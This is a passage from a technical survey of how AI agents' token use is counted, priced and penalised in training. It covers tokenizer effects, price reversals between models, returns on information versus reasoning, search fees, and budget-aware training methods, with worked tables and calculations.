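Other languages can widen the gap. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens for the same sentences in 18 languages. Tamil needed 7.65 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3's tokenizer, but only 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's. Under the same token cap, an agent could therefore read several times as much Tamil text with Gemma 3 as with Llama 3.

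A provider can also change the tokenizer between versions of a model. When Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same input could take 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At that ratio, a cap of 20,000 tokens holds the same text as about 14,800 old tokens, so the new model could reach the cap sooner even when producing the same text. The software developer Simon Willison found a ratio of 1.46 for one long prompt. The price per token stayed the same, but Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found that costs rose by 12% to 27% for users who switched, except on short prompts. Some of that increase may come from the longer reasoning that Opus 4.7 produces at higher effort settings.

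Even a single model can use different numbers of tokens for the same text, for example by writing a word as one token in one reply and as two shorter tokens in another. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) reports that this happens often, particularly outside English, so two users can pay different amounts for identical answers.

The computation per token varies even more. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. By this estimate, a token from a model with 7 billion parameters takes nearly five times as much computation as one from a model with 1.5 billion. The estimate leaves out the computation used to process earlier text, which grows with the length of the context. *Think or Remember* (2026) calculates that on Qwen3.6-27B this additional computation overtakes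 the estimated amount at about 124,000 tokens of context. A token generated at that point therefore takes about twice as much computation as one generated at the start.

The cost of a token also depends on how many requests the hardware processes together. At each step, the hardware reads the model's parameters once for the whole group, so a larger group divides the cost of that read among more requests. Aun and colleagues calculate that, for one model on one graphics card, the cost of an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the group grows from 1 request to 70.

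A meter that adds up across requests and ignores other customers' traffic provably can't match the true cost in every case. Suppose n identical requests each need T tokens. Let W be the data the hardware reads for the parameters at each step, and K the data it reads for one request's own context. The hardware reads T(W + nK) if it handles the requests together and nT(W + K), which is more, if it handles them one at a time. The meter gives the same total both ways, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

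Input and output prices also change over time, and not always in proportion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* that GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens in 2023, while GPT-5.2 costs $1.75 and $14. The price of an output token thus rose from twice that of an input token to eight times. An agent that replaced some of its thinking with reading would save a much larger share of its total bill at the newer prices.

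### Four units and their uses

| Unit | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens | Enforcing a cap, or comparing runs of one model on similar text | Ignores differences in price, computation and tokenizer |
| Price-weighted tokens | Comparing reading with thinking when the bill matters | The weights differ between providers and change over time |
| Estimated computation | Comparing open models of different sizes | Needs details of the model that many providers keep secret |
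| Fraction of the model's usual use | Putting different models under similar pressure | Gives no information about expense |

Price weighting converts every kind of token into an equivalent number of one kind. Nolasque and colleagues counted each input token as 0.17 output tokens. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) instead converts to uncached input tokens, using weights based on each model's own prices. A cached token counts as 0.2 for GLM but about 0.03 for DeepSeek, while an output token counts as about 3 for both. A run with 10,000 uncached input tokens, 100,000 cached ones and 2,000 output tokens therefore comes to about 36,700 units on GLM and 19,200 on DeepSeek. Comparing these totals requires multiplying each by that model's uncached input price.

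Oh and colleagues avoided this problem by pricing all their runs at the list price of one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Differences in cost then reflect how many tokens each agent used rather than differences in model prices. A common price doesn't correct for differences between tokenizers, and it may not resemble what an operator pays.

The accuracy of a computation estimate depends on the formula used. In *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) used such a formula to compare three ways of improving a small model's answers to mathematics problems. One method generated two answers of about 921 tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used a 72-billion-parameter model to choose between them. They estimated that this took 6.1 trillion operations in total, about the same as generating 2,048 tokens of reasoning with the small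 model. They found that the methods performed similarly at equal computation.

That total counts the large model as reading only about two tokens of each answer. If it reads all 921, at the same two operations per parameter, the total is about 271 trillion operations, 44 times as much. The comparison therefore greatly favours the method that checks its answers with a large model. Checking is a form of exploration, and leaving out this reading makes it appear to use almost no compute.

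R³-Bench expresses its token budgets as a fraction of the model's usual use. This unit suits a test of planning under scarcity, but it can't show which model costs less to run.

### When the lower price leads to the higher bill

Chen and colleagues tested whether list prices predict what a model will cost. They ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine datasets covering mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and open-ended chat. They defined each model's list price as the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens, then compared every pair of models on every dataset.

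In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. The rate ranged from 10.7% on open-ended chat to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions from many fields. In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, although its list price was about 40% lower.

Haiku ran with extended thinking switched off, while the other seven models reasoned before answering. In the paper's cost table, Haiku accounts for 25 of the 55 reversals, in which the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Among the other seven models, reversals occurred in 30 of 189 comparisons, or 16%. The largest of these was on a set of short factual questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 8.9 times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, even though its list price was less than half that of Opus. Some of the other reversals are close to ties, such as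 $70.55 against $69.57 on one set of puzzles.

Differences in reasoning length explain most of the reversals. Across the nine datasets, Gemini 3 Flash used 208.7 million reasoning tokens and Opus used 24.2 million. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a competition problem with answers of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. When Chen and colleagues removed the cost of reasoning tokens from the bills, the average number of reversals per dataset fell from 6.1 to 1.8, and the rank correlation between list price and cost rose from 0.563 to 0.873. A large improvement was likely, because the remaining bills cover only the visible answers and the prompts, which are the same for every model.

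The cost comparison also depends on the choice of questions. Chen and colleagues point out that Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more than GPT-5.2 over all nine datasets, at $643 against $527. Without MMLU-Pro, it would have cost 14% less. They didn't compare costs with accuracy, so their figures don't show how much either model costs per correct answer.

Either token use or token price can determine which agent costs less to run, so an operator has to know both. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents had to learn the hidden rules of unfamiliar text games. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5. It also cost less, despite higher token prices, because it averaged 0.56 million tokens per attempt at a game, compared with Sonnet's 0.73 million. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), price mattered far more than token use. GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much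 as Claude Opus 5 on the same 50 tasks, but its run cost $2, while Opus's cost $50.

The number of reasoning tokens a model uses on a single question also varies by chance. Chen and colleagues ran three of the models six times on each of 60 competition problems. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini.

The typical spread was 29% of the mean, and the paper concludes that even a perfect forecast would be wrong by at least that much on average. But 29% is a standard deviation, so the average error would be closer to 23% if the variation were normally distributed. Totals over many questions are much steadier, so chance is unlikely to explain the large reversals.

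### What a thousand tokens can achieve

Two agents may use the same number of tokens at the same price and still gain very different amounts from them. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, measured this on code that had failed its tests. They took 194 failed attempts at single functions and 126 failed repairs to larger software projects, then gave a model one chance to revise each. Before the revision, the model could receive any combination of three kinds of help:

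- **Computation** was a planning step of up to 2,048 tokens, with no new facts.
- **Information** was a short description of what the code had to do.
- **Feedback** was a report from running the failed code on public tests.

Lyu and colleagues tried all eight combinations of the three kinds of help, including none, from the same starting point. They scored each revision by the share of hidden tests it passed. The table gives the gain in that share per 1,000 added tokens when the model received only one kind of help. The ranges cover six models for single functions and four for larger projects.

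| Help | Single functions | Larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.54 to 1.25 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Feedback | 0.04 to 0.48 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Computation | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Information has the highest return partly because the descriptions are short. For Qwen3-32B on single functions, a description of about 150 tokens raised the score by 0.19, while planning raised it by 0.17 but took about 1,550 tokens, ten times as many. The benefit of planning also shrank with stronger models and was statistically indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

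The returns on information are higher than a working agent could expect, because another model wrote the descriptions while it could see the correct solution, and the token count covers only reading them, not producing them. For the larger projects, Lyu and colleagues also tested five passages retrieved from the project's code, the kind of information an agent could find for itself. These changed the average score by between −0.002 and 0.009, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The study shows how valuable the right information would be, but an agent may gain very little from the tokens it spends searching for it.

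Lyu and colleagues also tested whether tokens work as a common currency by predicting the score for each combination of help, first from its total tokens and then from the kinds of help it included. The kinds of help predicted better for every model on both sets of tasks, except for GPT-5.6 on single functions, where the two were about equal. Neither predicted well, and even the best prediction from the kinds of help accounted for only about 16% of the variation within a task.

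A fixed reward penalty per token can still be a sound way to account for resource use. At a penalty of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, for example, all six models should accept the function description and decline the planning step, but whether they should run the tests depends on the model. However, the agent can't infer a step's benefit from its length. For the same reason, an evaluator who sees only that an agent used 5,000 tokens can't tell whether it used them on the right things.

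The price may also need to vary by kind of token. For Qwen3-32B, gathering information yielded about 11 times as much as planning per token but about 24 times as much per dollar, because tokens the model reads cost less than tokens it writes.

When Lyu and colleagues let four models choose one kind of help, three requested feedback in 95% to 100% of cases. On single functions, all three did worse than if they had chosen at random. They may have expected the description to repeat a task they had already read and so underestimated its usefulness, rather than having a fixed preference for running tests.

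### Search fees, waiting and the user's time

Token counts leave out the other costs of running an agent, such as searches. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work within a limit on searches instead of tokens, and justified this by the price of a search. Google's search service for developers charges $5 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance, or half a cent each. The table shows how many output tokens cost the same as one search. The first three rows are from Sun and colleagues, and the others apply the same calculation to prices given earlier.

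| Model | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens equal to one search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.05 | 100,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $0.10 | 50,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | $0.25 | 20,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.50 | 1,100 |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | 360 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 100 |

For the small models, a token budget would leave out almost all of the expense. On one set of questions, Sun and colleagues' Llama agent averaged 1,215 tokens of output and retrieved text. Even if all of these were billed at the output price, they would cost about 0.006 cents, roughly an eightieth of the fee for a single search. The experiments searched a local copy of Wikipedia, so this fee would apply only if the agent used the live service.

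For an expensive model, the tokens used in a search cost more than the search fee. In the earlier example, a search with a 2,000-token result cost 2.2 cents in tokens at GPT-6 Astra's prices, and the fee would add only half a cent. A fixed conversion from searches to tokens therefore suits only some models. Xie and colleagues counted each search as 500 tokens, which equals this fee only at a price of $10 per million tokens. An evaluator who compares several models can avoid the problem by recording searches separately and adding their fees in money.

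Waiting time also matters, and a lower bill doesn't always mean a shorter wait. Aun and colleagues point out that handling more requests together lowers the cost per token but slows each request. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports elapsed time for coding agents alongside their input and reasoning tokens, so readers can take delay into account. Elapsed time also depends on the network and the load on the server, so a fair comparison needs similar conditions for every agent.

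A token count is especially misleading when an agent can ask the user for help. A 20-token question costs 0.1 cents at GPT-6 Astra's output price. If the user takes a minute to answer and values their time at $30 an hour, the answer costs 50 cents, as much as 10,000 output tokens. Under a token budget, asking would look like the most efficient way to learn anything, so an agent that minimised tokens would interrupt the user far too often.

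### Reporting results that others can re-price

A single cost figure becomes hard to use as soon as prices change. To let others recalculate it, an evaluation should report:

- the exact model version and its reasoning settings;
- uncached input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning tokens and visible output, as separate counts;
- the number of searches, other paid tool calls and questions to the user;
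- elapsed time;
- the prices used, with their date and currency;
- the score for each run, and how many times each task was repeated.

*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* follows much of this practice. It calculates its costs from saved records of every call, publishes its conversion rates with its measurements, and separately records the money charged.

When each kind of token has a fixed price, a run's total for each kind is enough to recalculate the bill. Recalculating the computation requires a record of every call, because the work per token depends on the context length at that point. Aun and colleagues propose keeping such records for commercial services so that operators can apply newer rates to old usage.

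Chen and colleagues' tables allow an approximate recalculation for MMLU-Pro. The reasoning costs below are the published token counts multiplied by the output prices, and the next row shows the rest of each bill.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 71.489 million | 1.804 million |
| Output price per million tokens | $3 | $14 |
| Cost of reasoning | $214.47 | $25.26 |
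| Cost of prompts and visible answers | $5.00 | $9.89 |
| Total | $219.47 | $35.15 |

If Google cut Gemini's output price and left its input price alone, the output price would have to fall to between $0.42 and $0.48 before the two models cost the same. The lower figure applies if the remaining $5.00 all came from prompts, which the cut wouldn't affect, and the higher figure applies if it all came from visible answers. The tables don't show how the $5.00 divides between the two. Gemini would therefore remain the more expensive model on these questions after any cut of less than 84%, provided it still used as many tokens.

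## Training models to spend tokens according to their value

Developers can train a model to use tokens sparingly by subtracting a penalty for them from its reward. Token charging then becomes a kind of reward charging, because each extra token lowers the reward, just as a search that carries a penalty would. What the model learns depends on the form of the penalty.

### Three forms of penalty

Let R be the reward for the outcome, C the number of tokens the model used and B a token limit.

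| Penalty | Reward in training | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | R − λC | Stopping when the expected gain from the next token falls below λ |
| Hard limit | R if C ≤ B, otherwise 0 | Finishing before B, with no reason to save tokens below it |
| Budget-conditioned | R − f(C/B), where B varies between runs and the prompt states it | Spending more when the stated budget is larger |

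In the last row, f is usually zero or small while C is below B, and grows once C exceeds B. Developers of large models already use such penalties. According to *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a linear penalty and Kimi K3 with a fixed reward of −1 for any run over its limit.

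The usual training methods sample several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that earn more reward than average. If every attempt exceeds the limit and loses the same amount, their rewards relative to the average don't change, so the model learns nothing from the penalty. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt to each task. Ding and colleagues' file-reading agent trained on a discounted reward and still learned to run a test before trying code, regardless of how much each action reduced the reward.

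### A linear price on reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to reward reasoning by its value minus its cost. For a question x with correct answer y, a piece of reasoning z earns

log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ · length(z),

where π is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, with or without the reasoning. Reasoning that raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.75 gains log 3, or about 1.1, before the deduction for its tokens.

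The model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question. The training software keeps those that score above the average for that question, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats the process five times. The 4,096 questions cover school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that keeps all reasoning that leads to a right answer, regardless of length.

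Average output fell by 23% for Llama 3.2 3B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher. De Sabbata and colleagues checked whether the models had learned to adapt the length of their reasoning to the question or only to write less. They called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The table gives the average reasoning length in tokens.

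| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3B model, STaR | 128 | 195 |
| 3B model, token penalty | 72 | 145 |
| 8B model, STaR | 129.5 | 202 |
| 8B model, token penalty | 89 | 139 |

The paper's conclusion that the method teaches adaptive reasoning is true only of the smaller model, which cut its reasoning by 44% on easy questions and 26% on hard ones. The larger model already reasoned less on easy questions under STaR, and the penalty cut its reasoning by 31% on both easy and hard questions.

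The size of the token penalty may be part of the reason. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ at 0.1, so 150 tokens of reasoning deduct 15 from the reward. Taken literally, the reasoning would have to make the correct answer about three million times more probable to offset that deduction, which is impossible on a multiple-choice question. Training still works because it compares pieces of reasoning only with one another, so the model learns which reasoning gets a higher reward, but not whether any of it helps enough to justify its tokens.

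Later methods made the decision more explicit. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) trains a small add-on to predict how much reward further thinking would bring. The model can then stop thinking when the predicted gain per token falls below a chosen threshold, which can be changed after training. Stopping unpromising reasoning early used up to 26% less computation than fixed cutoffs, at the same accuracy.

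Other researchers train the model to decide how much to reason before it starts. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, have it use its first token to choose between no, brief and long thinking, each with its own token cap. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, train only that first choice, using about 2% of the training computation of earlier adaptive methods. Learning an early choice takes little computation, but the model makes it before finding out how hard the problem is.

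### Solving or skipping under a hard limit

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to divide a strict token limit among several problems. Each exam has three mathematics problems, one each from an easy, a medium and a hard set, and the model must answer them in order within a total of 1,024 tokens. Before each problem, the model predicts whether it will need under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or over 512, or whether the problem is too difficult to attempt. If it predicts that the problem is too difficult, it writes "NA" and moves on.

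In the first of two training stages, the model imitates its own successful answers, each labelled with the number of tokens it took. Problems the model fails on every attempt are labelled "too difficult". The second stage is reinforcement learning on whole test papers, where a right answer earns a point only if its length matches the predicted level. The reward does not deduct points for tokens used. A skipped problem earns nothing, so skipping helps only by leaving tokens for the other problems.

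The table gives the average number of problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, solved per paper. The hardest problem comes first in the "hard first" papers.

| Training | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 | Hard first, 1,024 | Hard first, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| First stage only | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Both stages | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
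| Both stages, without cost levels | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |

Zhao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 417% over the best alternative that uses the same model. The 417% is the increase from 0.18 to 0.93, a difference of three-quarters of a problem per paper. Predicting cost levels helped when tokens were scarcer than in training, but slightly lowered the score at the training budget.

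Much of the gain probably has nothing to do with allocation. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096 tokens on the papers that put the hardest problem first, the trained model solved 38% of the problems and the original solved 21%. More than half of the 26-point gap at 512 tokens therefore remained, even though a model with 4,096 tokens has little need to ration them. The trained model scored barely higher than it had with 1,024 tokens.

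Training to skip can also make a model give up too early. In a multiple-choice version, the model after the first stage got 14.4% of the hardest questions right when they came last and 9.9% when they came first. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25% and used only a few tokens. Zhao and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model to guess, and they argue that cutting the hard question short preserved tokens for the easier ones. But the model usually had tokens to spare, since it used about 155 per paper on average when the hard question came first and the limit was at least 256.

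The model also makes the opposite mistake. In one example, it skipped the first problem and predicted that its answer to the second, which asks for the smallest five-digit palindrome divisible by 11, would be short. It then tried candidates one by one until it reached the token limit, so it never got to the third problem, an easy sum. On code papers with problems in mixed order and a 256-token limit, the method solved an average of 0.76 problems, while a coding model of the same size with an outside planner solved 0.97.

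### Budgets that change from run to run

Lamb and colleagues studied agents that must follow whatever budget the prompt gives. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. They trained a separate model for each kind of budget, which could limit tokens, app calls or steps. The agent receives its total and remaining budget at every turn. In each round of training, it makes eight attempts at a task under the same budget.

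The token budget covers only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. Instructions and text returned by the apps don't count toward it. Training this way therefore gives the agent an incentive to think less but not to read less, which could be expensive for an operator who also pays for input.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards. The table shows the values of five of them for a success and a failure at 0.5 and 1.5 times the budget. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, a method's rate of success within budget falls below the best method's rate at the same budget.

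| Reward | Success, half | Success, 1.5 times | Failure, half | Failure, 1.5 times | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| −1 for overspending | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear penalty from the start | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Linear penalty beyond the budget | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 14.0 |
| Linear penalty beyond the budget, plus a learned fixed penalty | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 to −0.75 | 2.9 |

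A linear penalty that starts only at the budget did worst. It still gives a reward of 0.75 for a success that runs 50% over, so the agent has little incentive to stop within the budget. The learned penalty in the last row rises whenever more than 5% of runs at a given budget overspend. The linear part then helps when all eight attempts overspend, because it still distinguishes a small overrun from a large one.

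The reward of −1 for overspending produced the best compliance but fewer successes. Suppose an agent near its limit can stop and earn 0, or continue with probability q of succeeding in time and earning 1. If it overspends when it fails, and overspending earns 0, the expected reward for continuing is q, so the agent should always try. Changing the reward for overspending to −1 lowers the expected reward to 2q − 1, so the agent should give up whenever q is below one half.

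Cutting off the model's attempts at the budget during training also did worse than letting them finish and scoring them zero, with a gap of 7.6 points against 3.3. A model whose attempt is cut off gets no training on what it would have done past the limit. But most of these comparisons rest on a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the worst method with two more random seeds, its results varied by about ten points at medium budgets, so small differences between the leading methods mean little.

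Without a penalty, the agents largely ignored their budgets. The untrained 9B model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs, and an agent trained only on task success used about the same number of tokens whatever budget the prompt gave. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it instructed agents to write small chunks of code and explore a little more than seemed necessary, but also to batch their calls and keep strictly to the budget.

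Agents trained with a penalty used more tokens and steps when the stated budget was larger and when the task was harder. Under a budget of 10 steps, the better agents made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 under a budget of 32. The agent trained only on success made about one call per step at any budget. When the budget limited app calls, however, the number of calls changed little with the size of the budget. No method kept agents within budget every time, so Lamb and colleagues advise operators with a strict limit to enforce it with a cutoff.

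### Learning when to search

AnySearch, Sun and colleagues' method for working within a search limit, trains a model on factual questions in two phases. For the first 100 training steps, the model sees a running count of its searches and must consider whether another is worthwhile, while its budget falls from five searches to one. For the remaining 400 steps, the prompt states only the total budget, which the software sets between one and five searches, favouring budgets at which the model does worst.

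A correct answer earns 0.5, plus a bonus for efficiency. For an agent that uses n of its B searches, the bonus is proportional to

(B − n)/B × [1 − (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min)],

where n_min and n_max are the fewest and most searches among the correct attempts at that question. The training software multiplies this by 0.3 and by the share of attempts that were correct. Suppose three of five attempts succeed under a budget of five, using one, two and three searches. Their bonuses are 0.144, 0.054 and 0. On questions the agent usually gets wrong, the bonus shrinks, so there is less pressure to save searches where they may be needed.

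With a budget of five, AnySearch's average accuracy across seven question sets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than the best alternative's on each of three small models. It also searched less. On one set, adding the efficiency bonus reduced searches from about 1.5 to 1.1 per question while accuracy rose from 34.8% to 37.5%.

To check for premature stopping, Sun and colleagues counted the questions that the agent got right when trained without the bonus but wrong when trained with it. There were 77, and on 41 of them AnySearch still had searches left. AnySearch also got 417 questions right that the agent trained without the bonus got wrong. These results are reassuring about the bonus, but the comparison can't detect questions where both agents stopped too soon. That is a real possibility, because the agent trained without the bonus used only about 1.5 of its five searches.

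The reward also includes a small bonus for correctly formatted output. Without this bonus, training collapsed after about 175 steps, when the model's responses became very short and it stopped trying alternatives.

### Shorter outputs or an internalised cost

A lower average token count doesn't show that a model weighs whether using more tokens is worthwhile, so researchers have to test a trained model under conditions it didn't train on. The most useful changes are a new budget, a new kind of task, a new penalty per token and a prompt that mentions no budget.

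| Method | New budgets | New tasks | New price in the prompt | No budget in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Sabbata and colleagues | No | Yes, a broad knowledge test | No | Yes, throughout |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, from 512 to 4,096 tokens | Partly, papers with four or five problems | No | No |
| Lamb and colleagues | Yes, but token budgets only within the training range | Yes, but only with step budgets | No | No |
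| Sun and colleagues | Yes, six to eight searches | Yes, five other question sets | No | No |

AnySearch's results on new budgets are weaker than they look. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, it averaged about 1.1 searches with a budget of six, so raising the limit would rarely affect it. On a harder set, its accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to 42% with eight, but that set has only 125 questions, so the gain is two or three answers. Lamb and colleagues' agents are better evidence because tight budgets constrained them and they changed how they worked.

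Sun and colleagues say that AnySearch has internalised budget-aware search, meaning that it no longer needs a running count. The trained agent did as well without the count as with it, while an agent that saw the count throughout training did worse when the count was removed. But the prompt still includes the total budget and the rule that each search uses one unit, and the agent can count its earlier searches in the conversation.

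New tasks are a stronger test of the linear penalty, because the prompts in De Sabbata and colleagues' experiments never mention a penalty for using tokens. On the knowledge test, their models used 28% to 36% fewer tokens than under STaR. The 3B model saved more on subjects that rely on recall than on those that need several steps of reasoning, such as physics, as a model that weighs the penalty should. But the 8B model scored 36.4% on the test, compared with 40.2% under STaR, a difference close to the margin of error.

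None of the four groups told a trained model that the penalty for using tokens had changed. Zhao and colleagues rescored their results with more points for harder problems, but they reused the old answers, so the model had no chance to respond to the new scoring. Berant and colleagues' clarification method is closer to what a test of that response needs, because it takes the size of each penalty as an input.

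The simplest addition to the work on budget-conditioned agents would be to test them without a budget in the prompt. If a trained agent then used as many tokens as it did before training, it would have learned only to follow stated limits. If it cut its searches equally on all questions, it would have learned a general habit of searching less. If it dropped mainly the searches that don't improve its answers, that would be good evidence that it had learned to weigh the benefit of a search against the tokens it uses. Even then, the agent would be applying the tradeoff between tokens and answer quality that its developers chose in training, which may be far from the one the user would choose.
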